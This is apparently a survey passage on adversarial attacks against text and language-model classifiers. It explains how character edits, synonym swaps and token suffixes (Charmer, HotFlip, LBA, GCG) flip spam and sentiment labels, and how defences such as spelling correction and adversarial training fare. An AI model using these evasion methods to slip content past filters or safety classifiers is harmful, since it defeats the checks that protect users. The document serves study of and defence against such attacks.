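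"Free cruise" is real evidence of spam, and a filter that ignored such cues completely would make more mistakes. But the sender controls whether they appear.

### Superposition

A more recent hypothesis is meant to explain which changes will work. It starts from the idea that a network represents each feature, meaning a property of its input such as "is in French" or "mentions a prize", as a direction in its vector space. A space with 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model probably has to represent many more features than that. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

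The overlap causes interference. When the network measures how strongly one feature is present, it also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it:

measured strength of feature *j* = *a<sub>j</sub>* + Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* (*v<sub>j</sub>* · *v<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *a* is the true strength of a feature, *v* is its direction, and the sum covers all the other features. Suppose 50 features each overlap with "not spam" by 0.05. In an ordinary message, perhaps three of them are active at a strength of 0.2, so their combined interference is at most 0.03. If an attacker finds an edit that activates all 50 at that strength, the interference rises to 0.5. Networks can learn to filter out small amounts of interference, but that protection fails when many contributions add up in the same direction.

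Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. When features are rarely active together, overlap causes less error, so the network stores more of them. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data, reduced both vulnerability and superposition.

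Gorton and Lewis then looked at ResNet18, an image classifier. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's vectors as combinations of a few features from a long list. It reconstructed the vectors of robust versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also increased the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the hypothesis, but a better reconstruction could have other causes. They could not change superposition in ResNet18 directly, and they acknowledge that other factors may contribute.

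In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) made more precise predictions. In their artificial task, a network receives several pieces of evidence for each class and must pick the class with the most. The researchers can recalculate the correct label after any attack, so they can tell whether a changed answer is wrong. The network has fewer internal dimensions than classes, which forces the classes to overlap. The researchers derived the best possible attack on this network mathematically. It changes each input in proportion to how closely that input's direction lines up with the difference between the target class and the original one, so it also changes evidence for seemingly unrelated classes.

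A standard gradient method found attacks that closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random changes. The theory also explains why an attack on one model can work on another. When the training data didn't determine how features were arranged, separately trained networks arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

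The results for real images are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. With two dimensions in that layer, the overlap between classes predicted the pattern of an attack well (a correlation of 0.89), but with ten the correlation was only 0.16. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that resistance to attacks nevertheless stayed low and roughly flat across these networks. Reducing the overlap in the final layer changed what the attacks looked like without making them much harder. Earlier layers may have had their own interference, or another weakness may have made the attacks possible. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

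### Measurements that contradict the simple hypothesis

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on image classifiers of several sizes in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features by how evenly the network's activity was spread among them. The count is exp(*H*), where *H* is the entropy of the features' shares of total activity. Two features with equal shares count as 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Their measure of superposition is this count divided by the number of neurons.

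Adversarial training increased the number of features in some networks and reduced it in others. In networks that separated two classes, the number rose to as much as twice its original level, but with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features, and smaller ones to lose them. Within a single ResNet-18, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose to as much as four times its original level in later ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while those without it have to drop some.

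This conflicts with what Gorton and Lewis reported for the same type of network. The two teams used different images and different indirect measures, and Shi and colleagues caution that either measure may reflect both how well the autoencoder worked and how the network stores features. The new results count against the simple claim that more features per neuron make a network easier to attack. They are weaker evidence against Stevinson and colleagues' version, in which vulnerability depends on which features overlap and by how much, because a network could gain features and still become more robust if the new ones interfered less with the decision.

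None of these three studies attacked a text classifier. The retokenisation experiments come closest. They showed that an attack on a language model can suppress one direction and leave other information mostly intact, but they did not test whether overlapping features were responsible. A direct test would change the overlap between features in a trained language model, keep everything else the same, and measure whether answer-changing edits became harder to find. Gorton and Lewis could not make that change in a real network.

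## How the edits are found, and how few are needed

An attacker looking for a flip has an optimisation problem. Among all the texts within *k* edits of the original, the attacker wants the one that the classifier gets most wrong. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure how wrong with a loss, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one:

loss(*S′*) = max<sub>*ŷ* ≠ *y*</sub> *f*(*S′*)<sub>*ŷ*</sub> − *f*(*S′*)<sub>*y*</sub>

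Here *S′* is the edited text, *y* is the correct label, *ŷ* is any other label and *f* gives the scores. The spam email in the first section scored 2.0 for "spam" and 0.5 for "not spam", so its loss is −1.5. The loss is the margin with its sign reversed, and the label changes when the loss reaches zero.

Trying every candidate would solve the problem exactly, but a 100-character message has up to 388 million versions within two edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard even for a mathematically simple class of classifiers, so no known method solves every case quickly. Attackers therefore use shortcuts. Most are greedy, meaning that the program finds the best single edit, makes it, and starts again from the edited text.

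A greedy search can miss two edits that work only together, so the number of edits it uses is an upper limit on the number needed. The attacks below differ mainly in how they find a good single edit without trying every possible one.

### Estimating the effect of an edit from the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that read characters instead of tokens. It received each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character present and 0 everywhere else. The gradient gives a number for each entry, which is how fast the loss would rise if that entry grew. Replacing character *a* with character *b* at position *i* lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss *J* is

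∂*J*/∂*x*<sub>*i,b*</sub> − ∂*J*/∂*x*<sub>*i,a*</sub>

Suppose that at the last letter of "mood" the gradient is 0.2 for "d" and 1.1 for "P". The estimated gain from writing "mooP" is then 0.9. For a 100-character text and a 96-character alphabet, one forward and one backward pass through the network give such an estimate for all 9,500 possible replacements. Insertions and deletions shift the rest of the word, so the method treats each one as a series of replacements, which takes more arithmetic.

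The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, but swapping one character for another is a large step, so the edit with the best estimate may not be the best edit. To find several edits that work together, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising texts at each step instead of one and recomputes the gradient for each. Finding three replacements this way takes about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Measuring every possible replacement exactly at each step would take about 10 × 3 × 100 × 96, or 288,000, forward passes.

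The classifier sorted news items into four topics. It labelled an item about a township's 100th birthday as world news with a probability of 57%. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it label the item as science and technology with a probability of 95%. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters in an item. It changed the label of more than 90% of the items, even when the classifier had to give the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9 for the attack to count as a success. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about four in a 100-character text. Most of these edits seem to have preserved the topic, since the median accuracy of crowd workers was 87.49% on the original items and 85.71% on the edited ones.

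Swapping whole words worked much less well. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a second classifier, which judged film reviews, and required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech. One or two swaps changed the classifier's label for only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. In some of these, the attack replaced a positive word in a negative review with a stronger one, such as "good" with "terrific".

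The method needs the model's weights, and the model must take characters as input. An LLM classifier takes tokens, and changing a letter can change how the tokeniser splits the word, so there is no gradient for the letter itself. Later white-box attacks apply the same kind of estimate to tokens, usually to choose tokens to append to a text. But the attacker normally has to send text, and the tokeniser may not split it into the chosen tokens. For example, a search might choose the tokens "cru" and "ise". Together they spell "cruise", which the tokeniser encodes as one token, so the model never receives the two that worked in the search.

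Attack programs usually check for this, but many check only the added text, so they miss cases where the end of the original message and the start of the addition merge into one token. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) presents a toolbox for testing chat models that checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 attack runs with 750,000 candidates, this check caught 2% more impossible token sequences than existing programs, and they occurred in 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were impossible. Together with corrections to spaces and end-of-turn markers, the change raised measured attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, test data and attack algorithm.

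Careless token handling had therefore made those models look safer than they were. The experiments used added text meant to make chat models answer harmful requests, so the 28% does not apply to classifiers. An attack that edits characters and tokenises each candidate avoids the token-handling problem, because it tests only text that someone could send.

### Ranking words, then replacing them

Black-box attackers have no gradient, but they can measure how much each word matters by leaving it out. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, define the influence of a token *t* as

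*I*(*t*) = *C*(*y* | *x*) − *C*(*y* | *x* without *t*)

where *C* is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label *y*. The simple spam filter in the previous section gave "Claim your free cruise today." a spam probability of 85%. Without "free" the probability is 40%, without "cruise" 48%, without "claim" 69% and without "today" 91%. An attack would start with "free", go on to "cruise", and leave "today" alone because it makes the email look less like spam. The ranking takes one query per word and requires only the probabilities.

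The second step is to replace the most influential words until the label changes. TextFooler tries words with similar meanings and filters the results for grammar. BERT-ATTACK uses a language model to find words that fit the context, and DeepWordBug puts a random typo in each of the top words.

Ranking saves many queries, but it measures the effect of removing a word, which can differ from the effect of changing its spelling. Wolf and colleagues found that cutting "river" into two tokens had a large effect, which suggests that this difference can matter. DeepWordBug also ranks the words only once, although the first edit may change which other words are important.

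Published attacks usually take their replacements from a general source, such as a list of similar words, regardless of which classifier they target. Chen and colleagues instead trained a small network to propose replacements for one target classifier. They rewarded the network when a replacement reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct label and kept the text's similarity score high. Most of the network was a frozen copy of BERT, so only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters changed in training.

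The attack cut accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per text on BERT classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. That count excludes the queries used to train the attacker, so it applies to someone who plans to attack the same model many times. In one example, the attack only replaced the full stop at the end of the second sentence with the letter "g". BERT had correctly answered "follows" with 92% confidence, but after the edit it answered "neutral" with 58%.

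### Charmer, step by step

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed an attack called Charmer that ranks positions in the text instead of words and repeats the ranking after every edit. They illustrate it on a film review that begins "allows us to hope that nolan is poised to embark a major career". The whole sentence has 105 characters, and BERT correctly labels it positive. Charmer then works as follows:

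1. It lists the 2 × 105 + 1 = 211 positions, counting the characters and the empty slots around them.
2. It tests each position by putting a space there and recording the loss. If the position already holds a space, it removes the space instead.
3. It keeps the *n* positions with the highest loss. The standard setting is *n* = 20.
4. At each of those positions it tries every character in the alphabet, and also tries leaving the position empty. The alphabet contains the 55 different characters that occur in this set of reviews, so this step tests 20 × 56 = 1,120 texts.
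5. It keeps the text with the highest loss. If the label is now wrong, it stops. Otherwise it returns to the first step with the edited text, up to a limit of ten edits, or 20 for longer news items.

Charmer needed only one round here, replacing the "l" in "nolan" with a dollar sign, after which BERT labelled the review negative. A director's name carries no obvious sentiment, so someone choosing which word to edit by its meaning would probably have picked a different one.

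For a 100-character message and a 96-character alphabet, each round takes 201 evaluations to rank the positions and 20 × 97 = 1,940 to try the characters. That is 2,141, about a ninth of the 19,497 needed to try every single edit. The saving grows quickly with more edits. Two rounds take about 4,300 evaluations, while trying every combination of two edits takes up to 388 million.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried values of *n* from 1 to 70 on reviews that averaged 214 positions. Success kept rising with *n*, but they settled on 20 because the gain beyond that was too small to justify the extra time. At every setting, choosing positions by their test results worked much better than choosing them at random, and the ranking added only about a quarter of a second per review.

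The same team also tried a variant of Charmer that uses gradients. It blends the internal vectors of all the candidate texts, adjusts the weights of the blend to increase the loss, and picks the candidate with the largest weight. A blend of texts is not itself a text, so that candidate may not be the best one. On news items, the variant flipped the classifier's label 86.9% of the time with an average of 7.33 edits, while ordinary Charmer flipped it 98.5% of the time with 3.68 and was only slightly slower. For character edits, trying real texts seems more reliable than following the gradient, even for an attacker who has the model's weights.

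### How few edits are enough

The table compares Charmer with two older attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average edit distance of the successful attacks. The film reviews are single sentences. In the inference task, RTE, the model decides whether a sentence follows from a short passage. Llama 2-Chat 7B is an open chat model that Meta released in 2023. It classifies a text by answering a question about it, the second design described in the first section.

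| Attack | BERT, film reviews | Llama 2-Chat 7B, film reviews | Llama 2-Chat 7B, inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 100% / 1.47 | 95.5% / 2.55 | 97.1% / 1.68 |
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% / 3.74 | 50.8% / 5.24 | 51.0% / 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 95.2% / 17.17 | 85.8% / 20.91 | 86.4% / 8.92 |

Charmer changed the classifier's answer on more texts than either of the other attacks, with much smaller edits. DeepWordBug also makes small changes, but it inserts random typos, so each change is less effective. On Llama 2, DeepWordBug's success rate was about half of Charmer's.

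Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran Charmer on BERT with a limit of one edit, and it flipped BERT's label for 64.0% of the correctly labelled reviews. At most 36% of those reviews were therefore 1-robust. The true share is probably lower, because the search tried every character at only 20 positions.

Running Llama 2 takes a lot of computation, so the attack on it used a faster version of Charmer. This version hides each token in turn to find the ten most important, tests up to 40 positions within them, and tries every character at only the best position. For a 100-character message of 20 tokens and a 96-character alphabet, this would take about 160 evaluations per edit instead of 2,141. The full search might have needed fewer edits than the table shows. It is therefore fairer to compare the Llama 2 result with that of a similar fast version on BERT, which changed the classification of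 all the film reviews with an average of 1.74 edits. Llama 2 was harder to attack on this task, but it needed less than one extra character edit on average.

The other results were similar. On BERT, Charmer succeeded 98.5% of the time on news topics and 97.0% to 100% of the time on three sentence-pair tasks. The news items needed the most edits, an average of 3.68, but some were more than 800 characters long. On Vicuna 7B, another open chat model, the version of Charmer that needs less computation changed the classification of 89.1% to 98.4% of texts, depending on the task, with an average of 1.6 to 2.5 edits.

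The edits mostly inserted punctuation and symbols, such as brackets, commas, question marks and dollar signs. They tended to come early in the text on two of the five tasks, news classification and one of the sentence-pair tasks, and did not cluster in any part of the text on the other three. For news, Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely on the headline at the start.

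The Charmer paper does not report a check of the edited texts by human readers, and some of the flips are doubtful. In one inference example, Charmer changed "not able to be searched" to "Got able to be searched". A reader might guess that "Got" was a typo for "not", but might also take the sentence to mean the opposite. In another, "likes" became "Yikes". An attack that tries every character and keeps whichever edit hurts the classifier most will sometimes damage the one word that decides the right answer. The true success rate is probably somewhat below the reported one, especially in tasks where a single short word matters. Film reviews usually contain several clues to their sentiment, so the problem should be smaller there.

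The edits also depend heavily on the model. Texts that Charmer had edited to fool one model fooled other models much less often. The highest success rate for any pair of models was 55.5%, on an inference task, and no pair exceeded 9.8% on news topics. Most edits of this kind would therefore fail for an attacker who cannot query the target and has to develop them on a different model.

### Spelling correction

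Most of these edits look like typos, so an obvious defence is to correct the spelling before classifying the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used film reviews to test two published defences, a neural spelling corrector from 2019 and a method from 2020 called robust encodings. The second method groups words with their likely misspellings and gives the classifier only the group, so a small typo should make no difference.

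Their designers had tested both against attackers who followed five rules. The attacker could edit each word only once, could not change its first or its last character, could not edit words shorter than four characters, and could use only lowercase English letters. People can usually still read words altered this way, so the rules are a reasonable attempt to preserve the meaning of every word. The table gives Charmer's success rate when it followed all five rules, ignored one, or ignored all of them.

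| Rules the attacker follows | Spelling corrector | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% | 0.96% |
| All except "only lowercase English letters" | 99.2% | 98.09% |
| All except "leave the first character" | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| All except "leave the last character" | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| All except "leave short words" | 74.6% | 0.96% |
| All except "one edit per word" | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

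Robust encodings stopped almost every attack that followed all the rules, but almost none once the attacker could also use digits, spaces and punctuation. Spammers have no reason to follow the rules, and they were already putting digits and spaces inside words in the early 2000s.

Spaces are especially effective because both defences treat anything between two spaces as a word. In one review, Charmer replaced the "a" in "charming" with a space, giving "ch rming". The corrector treated this as two misspelled words and changed it to "cold running". In another review, robust encodings turned "asto nding" into "also nothing". A reader would have recovered both words easily, but the defences gave the classifier words with a different meaning. With no rules, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits against BERT with the corrector and 1.47 against BERT alone, so the corrector made the classifier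 slightly easier to attack.

Both defences also reduced accuracy on unedited reviews, from 92.4% to 88.5% with the corrector and to 83.9% with robust encodings. On the RTE inference task, accuracy on unedited texts with robust encodings was 48.7%, while always giving the same answer would score about 50%. Charmer flipped only 65.9% of texts there when it followed no rules, but that is weak evidence of robustness, because a classifier that always gives the same answer can never be flipped.

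These results are strong evidence against the two systems and against testing a defence only on attackers who follow its designers' assumptions. They are weaker evidence against spelling correction in general. A modern language model would probably correct "ch rming" to "charming", because it can use the rest of the sentence. But an attacker could then search for edits that fool the corrector and the classifier together, as Charmer did here.

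### Training on edited texts

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a classifier's training data. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this with their gradient method, which was fast enough to attack every training example. The success rate of their attack fell from 98.2% to 69.3%, and the classifier's error rate on ordinary news items fell slightly, from 8.3% to 7.7%. Training on random character changes reduced the attack's success rate only to 95.6%, so training on edits chosen to cause errors helped much more. The researchers still considered 69.3% too high, and attributed it mainly to the difference between the quick attack used in training, which made all its changes at once, and the stronger beam search used in the test.

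Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on film reviews with either one-character edits from Charmer or word swaps from an attack called TextGrad. They then tested both versions against one-character Charmer edits and TextFooler.

After ordinary training, character edits succeeded 64.0% of the time and word swaps 95.2%. Training on Charmer's character edits cut their success rate to 20.3% but left the rate for word swaps at 95.2%. Training on word swaps cut their success rate to 71.4% but slightly raised the average for character edits, to 67.3%. Training on one kind of edit apparently gives little protection against the other. Both kinds of training also lowered accuracy on unedited reviews, from 92.4% to 87.2% with character edits and to 80.9% with word swaps.

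Character training therefore offered the better trade-off of the two, but it was tested only against an attacker who could make one edit, the same limit used in training. Against the ordinary classifier, the same attack's success rate rose from 64.0% to 100% when the limit went from one edit to ten, so the trained classifier might also do much worse against an attacker who can make two or three edits.

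### Newer models

BERT dates from 2018 and Llama 2 from 2023, so the small numbers of edits needed to fool them may not hold for current models. Much of the recent work still attacks older models. Chen and colleagues used BERT in their classifier tests, and *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) used BERT, its later version RoBERTa, and an older kind of network. Most of the paper's successful attacks on these misinformation classifiers replaced a single word. This result covers only the texts whose classification the attack changed, so it does not show how many texts could resist a one-word change.

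Some of the 2026 studies attack newer systems. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that makes small changes to text while preserving its meaning. In its tests, language models answered multiple-choice science questions in which only the wording or spacing had been changed. Doubling a space was sometimes enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Replacing words with words easily confused with them barely changed each model's overall accuracy. But it changed about fifty answers on each model, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which a test that reported only accuracy would have missed. These replacements could also flip an answer without changing the number of tokens, so longer or more broken-up text was not always the cause.

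Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, ran Charmer, DeepWordBug, TextFooler and several other attacks on Jev, the commercial typed decision model. Counting a decision as flipped if any attack succeeded, they flipped 69.7% of Jev's correct decisions across all their tasks. The rate fell to 36.6% when they also required two other language models to both recover the original answer from the edited text.

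The attacks succeeded more often on familiar tasks. When Jev chose between named options, they flipped 93.9% of its correct decisions about film reviews (73.5% after the check) and 81.2% of those about whether text messages were spam (64.6% after the check). Each task had only 50 texts. The attacks flipped more decisions than resending the same request eight times, so Jev's inconsistency cannot explain the result.

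Lan and colleagues also gave the edited texts to five other decision models without adapting the edits to them. The edits flipped between 38.9% and 51.9% of those models' correct decisions, and between 12.5% and 22.5% after the check. These figures are lower limits on the models' vulnerability, because an attacker who could query a model would search for edits that suit it.

These figures show that Jev still makes mistakes on edited texts that other models get right. They cover synonyms, rewritten sentences and added phrases as well as typos, so they don't measure how many character edits it takes to flip a prediction and aren't directly comparable with Charmer's 2.55 edits on Llama 2.

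*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found Jev much more stable under some of these changes. Replacing words with synonyms, rephrasing a sentence or reordering the options flipped at most 9.1% of its correct decisions, while repeating an identical request flipped 0.17%. The studies used different questions, and Hu and colleagues' may have been easier for Jev than Lan and colleagues', because 586 of their 862 reference answers were ones Jev itself had given consistently in ten repeated runs. Hu and colleagues also reported each kind of edit separately, while the higher figures count a success by any of several methods.

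The 9.1% is far below TextFooler's 95.2% on BERT, but much of the difference may come from stricter tests rather than from newer models resisting synonym attacks better. Hu and colleagues counted only edits that passed a review confirming that the right answer had not changed. When Morris and colleagues applied their own strict rules to TextFooler, its success rate against BERT fell to between 5% and 14%.

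The same review also rejected many character edits. Hu and colleagues used a greedy search with up to 1,024 queries per question and protected digits and other exact values from editing, but the review kept only 603 of the 822 edited questions (73%). Changing individual characters can still damage the information a question depends on, so these edits need the same check as word replacements before anyone counts them as flips.

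## How many queries and how much computation a flip costs

A tiny edit can take a lot of work to find. Charmer flipped BERT's label for a film review by changing one letter in "nolan", but it tested about 1,330 versions of the review first. An attacker who replaced words at random might get a wrong label within a few tries, but the edit would be much larger and readers would probably find it odd. An attack budget can limit the size of the edit, the work needed to find it, or both.

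Researchers measure the effort needed for a flip in queries or in computation. A query is one text sent to the classifier and the reply it returns. Queries matter to an attacker who uses someone else's model, because the owner may charge for them, limit them or notice them. Computation, counted in arithmetic operations, matters to an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware.

### What the attacker can see

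How much an attacker learns from each query depends on their access to the model. An attacker who has the weights can estimate the effect of every possible swap with one forward and one backward pass through the network. One who sees only the model's scores can measure the effect of one edit per query. If the attacker sees only labels, most queries return the same label as before the edit.

The simple spam filter from earlier gave "free" a weight of 2.1, "cruise" 1.8, "claim" 0.9 and "today" −0.6. If its constant is −1.2, "Claim your free cruise today." scores 3.0. Removing "free" lowers the score to 0.9 and removing "cruise" lowers it to 1.2, so an attacker who sees scores learns that these two words matter most. An attacker who sees only labels gets "spam" no matter which single word they remove. The label changes only when they remove both "free" and "cruise", which lowers the score to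 −0.9.

*LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to rank words without scores. It makes as many altered copies of a text as it has words, hides several random words in each copy, and records the resulting labels. It then fits a linear model to the results, which gives a word a high weight if hiding it tends to remove the original label. For a film review of 18 words, the average in the paper's data, the ranking takes 18 queries. The attack uses its remaining queries to replace the highest-ranked words with synonyms. It keeps ten candidate texts at a time, some close in meaning to the original, some further away and some chosen at random, because the labels don't show which candidate is closest to a flip.

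With 100 queries and at most 10% of the words changed, the attack succeeded against BERT on 29.2% of film reviews and 14.6% of news items, slightly better than the 27.0% and 13.7% reached by the best of four earlier label-only attacks. With 1,000 queries, the success rate on film reviews rose to 39.3%. Without the ranking, the attack reached only 30.1% at that limit, about the same as the full method with 100 queries. People labeled 76.7% of the edited reviews correctly, compared with 81.2% of the originals, so most of the edits seem to have left the sentiment intact.

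These rates are low partly because of the 10% limit. Guo and colleagues set no such limit for LBA, their 2026 label-only attack, and needed fewer queries. The table compares LBA with TextFooler, which uses the model's scores, in attacks on BERT using short film reviews. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average share of words changed.

| Queries allowed | TextFooler (scores) | LBA (labels only) |
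|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.7% / 11.4% | 90.7% / 14.0% |
| 100 | 51.9% / 13.9% | 93.6% / 12.4% |
| 150 | 73.2% / 14.9% | 94.6% / 12.1% |

The way the two attacks use their queries may explain why LBA does better than TextFooler with less information. On a 20-word review, TextFooler first uses about 20 of its 50 queries to rank the words one at a time. LBA first replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then uses its remaining queries to make the edit smaller and more natural. It restores original words where it can do so without losing the flip, then proposes different synonyms for the words that remain changed. Before sending a proposal to the classifier, it estimates whether the new text is promising from its fluency, its similarity to the original, and how often changes at that position have coincided with a wrong label. This estimate runs on the attacker's own computer,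 so rejected proposals don't use any queries.

The four older label-only attacks in the comparison also use the random start and have the same success rates as LBA, but LBA changes fewer words. With 50 queries on short reviews, it changed 14.0% of the words, against 21.6% for the best of the others. With 400 queries on long reviews, the figures were 4.2% and 14.1%.

Some of these edits change the meaning of short reviews, but this is less of a problem for long ones. LBA succeeded on 87.3% of long reviews with 400 queries. GPT-4o, which Guo and colleagues used as a judge, gave the correct label to 91.9% of the edited long reviews and 93.3% of the originals. This suggests LBA flipped the classifier's label without changing the meaning for about 80% of long reviews.

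LBA also worked on language models that classify by answering a question. With 50 queries on short reviews, it changed Llama 2's answers about 90% of the time, Vicuna's 97% and GPT-4o's 72%. It had to change more of the words for GPT-4o, 19.8% on average, so more of those edits may have altered the sentiment. Hiding the scores therefore means an attacker needs more queries to find a small, natural edit, but the attacker can still get a wrong label in few queries with a larger one.

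### Success rises with computation

Howe and colleagues studied cost over a much wider range of models and budgets. They built classifiers from ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and from several newer Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion. The models did up to six tasks: recognising spam, judging film reviews from the website IMDB, choosing which of two conversations had the more helpful assistant, choosing which had the more harmless one, deciding whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer.

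All three attacks add tokens to the end of the text. The baseline tries ten random tokens at a time. The strongest attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), also adds ten tokens but needs the model's weights. At each step it uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each added token, tests 128 texts, each with one of these replacements, and keeps the best. BEAST needs only the model's scores and builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time. At each step it keeps the seven best unfinished suffixes and tries seven continuations of each, so a full run tests about 1,200 texts.

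The correct label cannot change in the password and word-length tasks, because the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the second item. For the other four tasks, the team checked a random sample by hand.

Howe and colleagues compare models of different sizes by measuring an attack's computation as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model. A forward pass takes about 2*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, and a backward pass takes about 4*ND*. One GCG step on a 500-token email takes one forward and one backward pass for the gradient and 128 forward passes for the candidates, which adds up to 262*ND*, or 131,000*N*. Training on a text takes 6*ND*, and every Pythia model was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, so pretraining took about 1.8 trillion × *N*. The *N* cancels out, so one step takes about 0.00000007 of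 the pretraining computation at any model size.

The absolute amount of computation still depends on model size. For the largest Pythia model, one millionth of the pretraining computation is about 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which would take a processor doing 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second about three and a half minutes. For the smallest model, it would take about a seventh of a second. An attack using one millionth of the pretraining computation, about 14 steps on a 500-token email, flipped spam classifications about half the time.

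Success rose smoothly as the attacker spent more. If *ρ* is the attack success rate and *κ* the computation, the results roughly followed a straight line of this form:

log<sub>10</sub>(*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)) = *a* log<sub>10</sub> *κ* + *b*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and *a* measures how quickly those odds grow with computation. If *a* were 1, doubling the computation would double the odds, raising a success rate of 2% to 3.9%, or one of 50% to 67%. The attacks did not stop improving at any obvious budget, so a classifier that withstands a short attack may fail against a longer one. A developer could estimate how fast the risk grows by testing at a few budgets instead of one.

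### Larger models and adversarial training

Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, ten steps of GCG flipped almost every correct answer of the smallest Pythia model but fewer than 20% of those of the largest. On spam, the same attack did better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. In the word-length task, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

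Attacking larger models took more total computation because each query required more. Attacks on larger Pythia models also needed more steps to reach a given success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of steps.

Adversarial training had a much stronger effect than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts. At most 800 of these came from the pool, and the rest were unedited. The examples taken from the pool were mostly recent or especially difficult. The researchers also strengthened the attack, from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last.

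After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds took it below 5% for models of every size, and the improvement held when the team doubled the number of attack steps to 128. Accuracy on unedited texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas training BERT on Charmer's character edits had lowered it. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more.

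The protection depended on which attack came next. Training on GCG also helped against BEAST, the weaker of the two attacks, but training on a weaker attack helped less against GCG. GCG still succeeded up to 75% of the time against small models trained on random suffixes, compared with more than 95% before that training, and larger models benefited even less.

When the team inserted the added text 90% of the way through an email instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their protection, while some smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the added text came at the start, training on suffixes did not reliably protect models of any size. The team ran this last test only once per model because it takes a lot of computation. Changing text at the start means recalculating everything after it, whereas with a suffix the program can reuse its calculations for the unchanged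 text before it.

The failure may arise because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so text at the start can change how the model represents the whole email, which a suffix cannot do. This is a guess. Whatever the cause, a sender can put the extra text anywhere, so a defence trained only on suffixes leaves a gap.

Filtering out strange-looking text was not a good alternative. The team tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 texts and the highest perplexity within the text for only 2. Ordinary emails vary so much that any threshold would either miss many attacks or block many harmless messages.

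### When attacker and defender both spend more

Howe and colleagues next measured how much more computation an attacker needs when the defender does more adversarial training. For each model, they plotted the computation needed to reach a 2% attack success rate against the computation already used for adversarial training, on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's computation doubles the computation the attacker needs.

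Every slope was below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much compute only doubles the compute the attacker needs. If both sides double their compute, the attacker has about 1.4 times as much as needed to maintain a 2% success rate, so the success rate rises. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attacker put the added text 90% of the way through the email.

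This advantage is in how compute grows, and the attacker does not necessarily use less in total. Adversarial training protects every later message, but the attacker has to run GCG again for each one. On spam, adversarial training with 0.001% of pretraining compute reduced the success rate of an attack using one millionth of pretraining compute from 50% to under 10%. On the processor assumed above, that training would take about 35 minutes for the largest model, compared with three and a half minutes for the attack on one email. A spammer with many messages could easily use more compute than the defender and still fail most of the time.

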